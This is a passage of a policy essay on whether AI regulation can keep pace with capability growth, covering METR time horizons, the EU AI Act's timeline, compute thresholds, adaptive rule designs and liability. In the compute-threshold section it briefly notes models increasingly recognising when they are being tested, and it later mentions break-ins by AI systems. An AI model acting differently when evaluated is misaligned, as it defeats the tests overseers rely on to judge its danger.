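The estimate relies on a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed rating a model by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete. METR times skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's "time horizon" is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

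According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of five hours and 20 minutes. METR originally estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, it found a doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

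The choice of tasks affects these rates. For the period since 2023, METR's older task set gives a doubling time of 165 days instead of 131. Other choices matter less. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

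The best models have also become too capable for the test to measure well. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, after METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) called that forecast much too conservative. The 95% range for METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In May METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A new assessment in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure". If a legislature had written METR's test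 into a bill in March 2025, the test would have stopped measuring the best models reliably within 14 months, probably before the bill became law.

Capabilities are also getting cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year, halving roughly every three months. Some costs have fallen much faster. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop. Regulators therefore have less time between a capability's first appearance in an expensive model and its arrival in products anyone can afford.

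### How long the AI Act took

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by use. It called for banning a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and setting requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. A general-purpose model has no single use to sort it by, since the same model can write a poem or screen a job applicant.

EU governments had begun to discuss general-purpose AI models before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but their joint position on the AI Act, adopted a week after the launch, left most of the details for later. The European Parliament added specific duties in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy pushed for self-regulation instead, but in December negotiators agreed on a separate set of binding duties. All providers of general-purpose models must document them, and providers of models that pose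 "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

| Step | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | 0 |
| ChatGPT launches | November 2022 | 19 |
| Negotiators agree on general-purpose models | December 2023 | 32 |
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 40 |
| Bans apply | February 2025 | 46 |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 52 |
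| Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 64 |
| Most high-risk duties apply (originally August 2026) | December 2027 | 80 |
| Duties apply to high-risk AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) | August 2028 | 88 |

The Act's duties for general-purpose models, which negotiators added midway, became enforceable before the high-risk duties that had been in the proposal from the start, so legislation alone did not set the pace. The Commission supervises general-purpose models itself, and only a few dozen companies make them. The high-risk duties cover far more firms and depend on national authorities and on technical standards, which were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, and the amending law that delayed the sandboxes delayed them too.

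Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. In the year before, providers had legal duties that the Commission could not enforce with fines.

### The arithmetic of a slow rule

If something doubles every $D$ months and a rule takes $L$ months, then by the time the rule is ready the thing has grown by a factor of

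$$2^{L/D}$$

METR estimated in 2025 that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months. At that rate, it would double about nine times over the AI Act's 64 months, a 560-fold increase. The result is sensitive to rounding, since METR's unrounded estimate of 196 days, about six and a half months, gives an increase of almost 1,000-fold.

| Time the rule takes | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 89 days |
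|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months, like US drone registration | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 6.9 | 17 |
| 32 months, from the deal on general-purpose models to enforcement | 24 | 170 | 2,000 |
| 64 months, from the proposal to enforcement | 560 | 30,000 | 3.9 million |

Halving the time a rule takes reduces the growth to its square root, from 560-fold to 24-fold in the seven-month column, while halving the doubling time squares the growth, so small errors in the trend become very large over five years. The two right-hand columns of the last row should therefore not be taken literally, because they apply recent rates to 2021 and 2022, when METR's measurements indicate slower progress. A doubling time of seven months until the end of 2022 and 131 days after that gives about 13 doublings, hence the figure of 8,000. That figure also assumes that the trend has continued since METR estimated it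 in January 2026. Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), supports this assumption, putting the doubling time at four months and describing some capabilities as still growing exponentially.

### What the multiple does not mean

METR rates how hard a task is by how long it takes people, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The horizon therefore doesn't describe how long a model can work unsupervised, and a model with an 8,000 times longer horizon is not 8,000 times more capable.

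The same proportional increase in task length can mean different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 of METR's tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take half an hour, but difficulty rose steadily for longer tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

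The tasks are also more clearly defined than most work, with full instructions and a result that a computer can check. The human times are for people who are new to the project. A 50% chance of success would be far too low for many jobs. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries, describes AI agents as reliably completing some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. That is much shorter than the five hours METR measured at 50% success a few months earlier.

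Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is expected because real work inside a company is messier than test tasks, but Naam finds that the gap is growing.

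A more basic limitation for regulators is that the time horizon measures neither danger nor how outdated a rule is. A rule goes out of date when the facts it relies on change, and rules rely on very different facts. The AI Act's ban on social scoring applies whether a model can do five-minute tasks or 16-hour ones, but a security rule written when models could complete only five-minute hacking tasks might be useless against a model that can carry out a whole break-in.

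### Why compute thresholds wear out

Compute thresholds rely on a link between the computation used to train a model and what it can do. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations (basic arithmetic steps). Ten thousand chips that each do a thousand trillion operations a second would reach that threshold in about 12 days. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also uses 10^26.

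Legislators had good reasons to choose compute. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and officials can check the figure against chips and electricity bills. Bigger training runs have usually produced more capable models. Measuring compute also avoids the problem of models recognising when they are being tested, which Bengio and colleagues describe as increasingly common.

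Better algorithms let a developer get the same capability with less computation, which weakens the link between the two. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that the computation needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 fell about 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. If larger models followed the same trend, a capability that took 10^25 operations when negotiators settled on the EU threshold in December 2023 would take about 6 × 10^23 three years later, far below the threshold. Improvements measured on a small, old model may not carry over fully to the largest ones, but even half the yearly rate would eventually move many models under the threshold.

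Reasoning at run time also weakens the link between training computation and capability. Developers now let models use much more computation while answering, to work through intermediate steps, and Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software and science. The EU threshold counts only training computation. If giving a model 100 times more computation per answer improved it as much as ten times more training, a model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations could match one trained with 4 × 10^25 on hard problems, although only the larger one would cross the EU's threshold. Users could also add the extra computation long after the regulator had classified the smaller model.

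As chips get cheaper, the threshold catches more and more ordinary models. GPT-4 was probably the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and by mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30. The AI Act allows for both kinds of error. A company can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk even though it exceeds the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation. Used this way, compute is a reasonable first filter for deciding which models to examine, but a poor measure of how dangerous they are.

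### When the government already has the power

Governments can sometimes regulate new AI models with rules they already have. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order asking for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used existing export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), calls the result a licensing system in practice.

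This is a strong counterexample to the idea that government is always years behind AI. A time horizon that doubles every 131 days would have grown by only about a tenth during those 19 days. The remedy worked because one company controlled every copy of the product, which is also why California could stop Cruise's robotaxis within weeks. If Anthropic had published the models' weights, export controls could not have brought them back.

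Acting fast is different from learning fast, though. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials had good evidence of danger in June, or why they let the models return in July. A broad power that officials can use without explanation lets them act sooner, but it leaves much less of a public record for others to learn from.

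Some regulators want more of this flexibility. Nikhil Rathi, head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, said in a June speech that "legislation will never keep up," according to PYMNTS's *FCA Boss Warns AI is Moving Faster Than The Law* (2026). He said firms offering "buy now, pay later" loans took about six years to come under the authority's regulation, and he wants it to be able to act on AI risks before legislation catches up. The authority already supervises banks and insurers, so it can do this when they use AI. A regulator with no existing power over the companies involved would find it harder.

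### Does slow adoption give institutions time?

The arithmetic compares rules with capabilities, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this is the wrong comparison. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress from adoption, as the UN panel does, and argue that adoption proceeds only as fast as people and organisations can change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. In risky fields such as medicine, safety rules slow adoption further. On this view, institutions have time to adapt, and $D$ should be the time serious use of AI takes to double, which may be years.

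Some of the latest evidence supports them. METR's November update included tasks that require judgment. In one, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. Developers improve models mainly by rewarding correct answers. This is easier in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, than in work where success is hard to define or takes years to show.

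Adoption looks fast by some measures, however. Bengio and colleagues say people have taken up AI faster than they did the personal computer. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a week counts as a user but has hardly changed how they live or work. They are right that the number of users is a poor measure of how deeply AI has entered the economy.

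Their argument works best for harms that require wide adoption, such as mass unemployment. It works less well for misuse, because one attacker with access to a capable model can cause harm even if hospitals, law firms and everyone else have yet to adopt it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons.

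It also offers little protection against faster AI research, which depends on adoption in only a handful of companies. METR studied one of them in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's AI capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to three times. METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase.

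Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the removal and said that the evidence had several plausible interpretations. A government official who reads the published version therefore learns the conclusion but cannot check it, much as outsiders could not check Facebook's internal research.

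If the pace of AI research doubled and the time horizon followed, a one-year rule would face 48-fold growth instead of sevenfold. Whether the pace would then keep rising by itself is a separate matter. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for such a self-sustaining acceleration:

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}+\varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

Here $A$ is the efficiency of AI algorithms, $\dot{A}$ is the rate at which researchers improve it, and $C$ is the capability of AI models. Each $\varepsilon$ is an elasticity, the percentage by which the first quantity in its subscript rises when the second rises by 1%. In most industries, $\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}$ is well below one, because new ideas get harder to find. The product $\varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is AI's contribution, since better algorithms make more capable models, which help find better algorithms. If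 $\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}$ were 0.4, AI's contribution would have to exceed 0.6 for the sum to exceed one.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for AI progress to become self-sustaining, each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Reports from AI engineers imply a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, so progress is not yet self-sustaining, but the figure has been rising. Shortages of chips, data or human judgment could also hold progress back. The estimate is from September, before METR published its assessment, and both are very uncertain.

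Nobody can tell legislators how fast AI will progress. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress by 2030 will slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reports that the median forecast in a large survey was 2047 for AI that outperforms humans at every task, but that the leaders of some AI companies expect human-level AI within one to four years. If those leaders are right, annual assessments will come too late to inform decisions, and officials will need to track several indicators continuously. The *International AI Safety Report* is annual, and in the year between its two editions, the length of the programming tasks that AI could reliably complete roughly tripled.

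Like the UN panel, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", and they stress that acting too early can also do harm, because governments can lock in measures that don't work. For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 European policymakers, academics, think-tank staff and industry representatives in two rounds in mid-2024. In the first round, 81% thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. One respondent objected that this was an old argument and not always true, since laws set out values to which new technologies must conform. The panel was small and self-selected from 203 people invited, and hardly anyone from industry took part, so the percentage is only a rough guide to expert opinion.

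The experts worried less about the AI Act's wording than about the people applying it. When asked what would keep the Act effective as AI changed, 84% of them rated enough resources for the Commission's AI Office and national authorities as somewhat or very important, the highest share for any of the six options. Regulatory sandboxes came last. One respondent noted that the Act had taken years to draft and that many people still saw it as rushed.

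## Can rules be written so that they update in time?

A legislature that expects a rule to go out of date can plan how to revise it. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends such planning as the default for new technologies, because regulators know little about them at first and the technologies keep changing. The main designs differ in what prompts an update, who decides on it and how long it takes. Most are too slow for rules that depend closely on what AI can do. The fastest is a trigger rule, which brings a duty written in advance into force when a test shows that a technology has reached a certain level, but it works only as long as the test does.

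### Reviews and expiry dates

The simplest plan is to review rules on a fixed schedule. Since 1977 the US Clean Air Act has required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air-quality standards every five years. The agency set an ozone standard in 1979 and finished reviews in 1993, 1997, 2008, 2015 and 2020. These dates were just over eight years apart on average.

In *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, Bennear and Wiener (2021) report that every American president since the 1970s has called for reviews of existing rules, but progress has been slow. They partly blame a mismatch between the goals of a review and the institutions that carry it out. A review can be used to decide whether a rule is still relevant, to improve it, or to learn how to write other rules. The agency that wrote the rule has the data to improve it, but little reason to announce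 that its whole approach was wrong.

European digital laws often require reviews, but few require anyone to act on the findings. Schrepel's *Adaptive Regulation* (2026) scored eight EU laws passed between 2022 and 2024 on 14 features that help a law adapt. Nearly all of these laws require reviews, typically every three to five years, and the first full review of the Cyber Resilience Act is not due until 2030. Only the European Commission can start a revision of any of the eight. Schrepel proposes letting member states with at least 35% of the EU's population demand a review, so that problems the Commission overlooks or ignores can still reach the agenda.

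The AI Act does better than most rules, with annual reviews of its banned practices and its list of high-risk uses. In July 2026 the EU added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites the spread of such systems since the Act's adoption as the reason for the ban. The rule therefore changed in response to evidence, about two years after the Act became law. The change was quick partly because legislators could add the ban to a bill that the Commission had already proposed in November 2025, mainly to postpone other duties.

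A sunset clause goes further than a review, because the law lapses unless the legislature renews it. The American law under which drug companies pay for FDA reviewers expires every five years, and Congress has renewed it six times since 1992. The 2007 renewal, three years after Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx, came with new powers for the FDA to order safety studies of drugs already on sale. Companies and the agency both want the fees to continue, so they have to negotiate before each deadline.

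An expiry date forces legislators to decide whether to renew a law, but it doesn't give them evidence of whether the law works. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lapsed on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown, and Congress revived it six weeks later. Nobody had concluded in the meantime that the law was good or bad. If AI progressed faster, legislators could set shorter expiry dates, but renewing a law like the AI Act every year would mean repeating a debate that took more than three years the first time.

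### Amending the annexes

Legislators can avoid much of this by letting an agency change the technical parts of a law. The EU calls these changes delegated acts. The Commission drafts one, and it takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. Delegated acts can change only "non-essential" elements of a law, which in the AI Act include the list of high-risk uses and the compute threshold for general-purpose models.

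Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission must amend that threshold "when necessary" to keep up with better algorithms and hardware, but the Commission itself decides when an amendment is necessary. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, February 2026) summarised an internal note that made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would soon cross the threshold and that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one.

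Delegated acts are fast enough to keep the threshold up to date. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability about 2.5-fold a year, the threshold agreed in December 2023 was off by a factor of four by June 2025, before the duties attached to it applied. One delegated act a year would have kept the error within about 2.5-fold.

Changing the threshold would not fix everything, though, because a higher one would spare ordinary models but miss more of the small, efficient ones, and a lower one would do the reverse. The Commission may also add benchmarks and other indicators, which would help more because they measure what a model can do. But work on the criteria for systemic risk was put off in the same internal note.

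### Broad principles, and who fills in the details

A law written in general terms might not need amending. Schrepel's *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025) argues that this is impossible for AI, and offers the AI Act as proof, since the categories in its original draft did not fit general-purpose models. According to Schrepel, no flexible reading of the text could have covered those models, and legislators could add a new chapter only because they had not yet passed the law.

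The example supports a conclusion about only some rules, because the categories failed but the ban on social scoring did not. Schrepel accepts that some principles last, such as the prohibition of slavery, but objects to treating technical rules the same way. The example also counts against relying on adaptive mechanisms, because the power to amend annexes would not have allowed regulators to add the missing chapter. A new kind of technology may require new legislation even if the old law has clauses for updating it.

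Broad wording also passes the work of updating to someone else. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, and leaves technical standards to explain how. A firm that follows an approved standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume it complies unless they have evidence otherwise. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for the standards by April 2025. In October 2025 they adopted what their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures to deliver them by the end of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

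Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, attributes the delay to the scope of the task, the size and diversity of the committee, and requirements that no existing international work covered. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission must still check each published standard against the Act before the standard gives firms any legal protection. The amending law gives late standards as a main reason for postponing the first high-risk duties by 16 months, although legislators had left these details to experts partly to keep the Act flexible.

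A small drafting group can write standards faster than a full committee, but a small group is also easier for a few companies to dominate. A complaint to the European Ombudsman concerned the transparency of the standards bodies and the range of experts on the AI committee.

The code of practice for general-purpose models took only about ten months, from September 2024 to July 2025. Independent experts drafted it, with comments from around a thousand participants. It is legally weaker than a standard. The amending law describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and no presumption of conformity, although companies can use them to show how they meet their duties.

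### Soft law

Codes like this belong to soft law, which covers guidelines, principles and private standards that nobody can enforce directly. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant argues that soft law is easier to try out and abandon than legislation. He recalls that some people had insisted 15 years earlier that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, and the US still had no such law. Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, describes soft law as the new normal, especially in fields such as social media, where the First Amendment limits formal regulation.

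Marchant and a colleague collected 634 soft-law programmes on AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that their commitments were met. Programmes worked better when an outside party could punish breaches. Leading journals, for instance, won't publish stem-cell research that ignores agreed standards. Courts and insurers can have a similar effect if they treat an industry's code as the measure of reasonable care.

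AI companies have no equivalent of the journals, and Marchant admits that firms are less likely to follow a guideline that reduces their profits. Soft law can keep up with faster progress better than legislation because it can be rewritten in weeks. But faster progress usually brings more competition, which makes it more expensive for any one company to obey.

### What sandboxes have shown

Regulatory sandboxes should help with a different problem, the regulator's lack of evidence. In *Agile AI governance*, a World Economic Forum article, Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga say that pilots and sandboxes show how policy can evolve as fast as technology, but they give no example of a sandbox that changed a rule. Banifatemi works for Cognizant, whose AI monitoring product the article recommends.

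The best-studied sandbox is the one Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened in 2016. In 2017 the authority reported that it had accepted 50 of the first 146 applicants, and that about 90% of the firms that finished testing in the first group were moving towards a wider launch. Because firms entered in successive groups, Giulio Cornelli and three other economists could compare those already inside with those yet to enter in a 2020 working paper for the Bank for International Settlements. Firms raised about 15% more capital after entering, and their chance of raising any rose by about 50%.

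These results are good for the firms and probably reflect investors' greater confidence in companies that a regulator has looked at, but they would look the same if the regulator had learned nothing. A study of regulators' learning would count the rules and guidance that changed because of a test, and the tests whose bad results the regulator published. The 2025 review of financial sandboxes that Buscemi and colleagues cite found little evidence that regulators benefited in these ways, and American auditors found much the same with drone trials. Like any small trial, sandboxes are also likely to miss rare harms.

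Regulators have had little time to learn from the AI Act's sandboxes. Spain started early and chose 12 high-risk systems in April 2025, but most countries now have until 2 August 2027 to open a sandbox, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. The first large set of high-risk duties applies four months later, so a sandbox that opens on the deadline and runs a six-month test will produce its first results after firms have to comply. The amending law also lets the Commission's AI Office run an EU-wide sandbox for some systems built on general-purpose models, which could spare national authorities from repeating the same tests.

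### Trigger rules

With a trigger rule, legislators or regulators debate and write a duty in advance, along with the measurable condition that will bring it into effect. Britain's limits on fracking, one of the case studies in the UK government's *Closing the Gap* (2022), worked this way. A company had to stop injecting fluid for at least 18 hours if it caused a tremor of magnitude 0.5 or more. Cuadrilla had to stop several times near Blackpool in late 2018, without any new decision by ministers. Companies asked the government to raise the limit, and it refused.

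The rule did not prevent a magnitude 2.9 tremor in August 2019, which struck almost three days after Cuadrilla had stopped pumping. The government suspended fracking in England that November. A rule triggered by an effect can act only once the effect appears, which may be too late.

An essay in the JOLT Digest, an online publication of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, proposes something similar for AI: passing laws now with provisions that would come into force depending on AI's effects. This would work much better for job losses, which governments already count every month, than for a biological attack. For sudden harms, the trigger has to be an AI capability that comes before the harm.

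AI companies already use capability triggers in their safety frameworks. A company names a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and tests for it before releasing a model. If the model reaches a set threshold, the company applies stronger safeguards, such as tighter security for the model's weights. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached such a threshold. The safeguards were ready on the day of release, probably sooner than a legislature could have required them.

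Models can become too capable for a test to measure, as happened with METR's time-horizon measure. By early 2026, most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability could no longer measure its models' ability, and the company relied partly on asking its own staff whether a model could replace a junior researcher. A statute could deal with this by treating a threshold as crossed whenever its test stops producing reliable results, which would also give developers a reason to pay for better tests.

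Even when a test works, developers and regulators can disagree about its result. Under a rule triggered at a time horizon of 24 hours, the developer of Claude Opus 4.6 could point to METR's central estimate of about 12 hours, and a regulator could point to the top of its range, 66 hours. Regulators therefore have to specify in advance which figure counts.

The biggest weakness is that companies can rewrite their own thresholds. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. About a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the set of insiders against whom its new security measures had to protect. In February 2026 it dropped a commitment to hold back more capable models until it had adequate safeguards, arguing that a pause by one company could leave less careful developers to set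 the pace. Some of these changes may have been sensible responses to experience, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed its rules because of what it learned or because of pressure from competitors.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI lets large developers change their own safety rules but requires them to do so publicly. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, review it at least once a year and justify any material change within 30 days. The law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of a company's revenue. Developers still choose the thresholds, so a company can lower its standards and comply with the law by meeting the new ones.

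The EU's code of practice also lets companies define their own levels of risk, but the Commission can now test models itself. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or about one for each model Epoch AI had counted above the threshold a year earlier.

### The cost of constant revision

Firms need to know what the law will require of a product when they finish building it. Schrepel accepts that constantly changing rules would undermine business planning, but argues that legal certainty does not require rules to stay fixed. Firms can prepare if they know when reviews will happen and which measurements will prompt a change. Schrepel compares this to traffic lights in Amsterdam that respond to waiting cyclists without confusing anyone.

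The traffic-light comparison is too generous to adaptive rules, because a cyclist needs to know only the light's current colour, while a company planning a two-year project needs to know which rules will apply when it finishes. Trigger rules do better here than annual revisions, because the company can read its future duty today even if it doesn't know when that duty will take effect. Schrepel's stronger points are that obsolete rules also cost money and that an adaptive law can be loosened as well as tightened. *Regulatory Trial and Error*, in The Regulatory Review, concludes that reviews should count the cost of changing a rule as well as the benefits.

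Regulatory capture is harder to address. Each revision gives the industry another chance to weaken the rule, and large companies can afford to take part in every one, while parents, patients and small firms mostly cannot. Companies may also design products to avoid a trigger, for example by training a model just under a compute threshold. Opening reviews to more participants would help a little. It would probably help more if the regulated companies did not employ or fund the people who do the measuring, and if any looser threshold applied only to later models, so that no company could loosen the rule for a model it is about to release.

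### How fast is too fast?

As a rough estimate, suppose a rule stays useful until the quantity it relies on has grown fourfold, which takes two doublings. A design that takes $L$ months to update then fails once the doubling time falls below $L/2$ months.

| Design | What prompts an update | Who decides | Months to update | Fails if doubling takes less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year review, as for ozone | The calendar | The agency | 98 | 49 months |
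| Five-year sunset clause | The calendar | The legislature | 60 | 30 months |
| European AI standards | A request from the Commission | Committees of experts, then the Commission | 43 (planned) | 22 months |
| Sandbox, then a delegated act | Test results, if anyone uses them | The Commission | 24 (assumed) | 12 months |
| Annual review, then an amending law | The calendar, then a proposal | Parliament and Council | 20 | 10 months |
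| Delegated act | The Commission's judgement | The Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | 12 (assumed) | 6 months |
| Code of practice | An invitation to redraft | Experts and companies | 10 | 5 months |
| Trigger rule | A measured capability | Whoever runs the test | 1 for the duty, 9 for a new test (assumed) | 3 months |

Delegated acts and codes can keep up if the computation needed for a given capability halves about every nine months. But METR estimates that the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles every 131 days, or 4.3 months, and only a trigger rule can keep up with that pace.

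The result depends heavily on the assumption that a rule stays useful through a fourfold change in capability. A rule that stayed useful through a thousandfold change, or about ten doublings, could work with a five-year sunset clause even if capability doubled every six months. It may therefore be easier to make a rule depend less on capability than to revise it faster.

The figure for trigger rules is calculated differently because the duty is already written but the test goes out of date. METR's test lasted 14 months, or a little over three doublings. If a new test takes nine months to build and lasts for three doublings, testers fall behind once capability doubles faster than every three months. METR estimates that capability has doubled every 89 days since 2024.

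## Which safeguards work even when the rules are out of date?

A trigger rule stops working when nobody can build new tests quickly enough. Liability, insurance, incident reports, audits and fast software repairs depend less on the regulator predicting what a technology will be able to do. But they need courts, loss records, auditors and technicians, and much of this barely exists for AI. Most of the evidence that they work comes from other industries, though a series of break-ins by AI systems in 2026 has added some early evidence about AI.

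### Liability

A company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of, and it usually knows its product better than officials do. The legal economist Steven Shavell made this argument in 1984, but added that liability works badly when a company can't pay for the harm or is unlikely to be sued.

Some of the best evidence comes from workers' compensation, under which American employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault. Around 1990 the economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated that workplace deaths would have been at least a fifth higher without it. But a workplace injury is easy to trace to an employer, and few injuries cost more than the employer or its insurer can pay.

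Disasters are different because a company can lose no more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. Society's expected loss is $1 billion, but the company's is only $10 million, so it has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

Diffuse harms are hard to prove even against a rich company. In American civil courts, a plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused their harm. If Facebook's arrival raised the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%, it was responsible for two of every 27 cases. Without other evidence, the chance that it caused a particular student's depression is about 7%, far below the 50% threshold, however many students the site harmed in total. Plaintiffs can still win with evidence about their own lives, as one did against Meta and YouTube in Los Angeles.

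The EU is making it easier to prove that a product was defective. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software and is due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. Under it, courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

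Developers are the main opponents. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that eight members of Congress from California intervened in 2024 over SB 1047, a stricter state bill on AI, and that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, the narrower law on frontier AI that Newsom signed in 2025, lost its liability provisions before he signed it, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

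Liability can also make users less careful. In 1994 Congress ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that the chance of an accident in those planes then fell by about 14%, probably because owners and pilots took more care. This objection matters less for AI harms to strangers, who have no way to be more careful.

### Compulsory insurance

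Compulsory insurance reduces the problem of companies that can't pay. If the company in the example had to carry $10 billion of cover, a fair premium would be about $100 million a year, ten times its expected loss without insurance. A company that made itself safer could ask for a lower premium, so outsiders could also learn something about its risk from the price.

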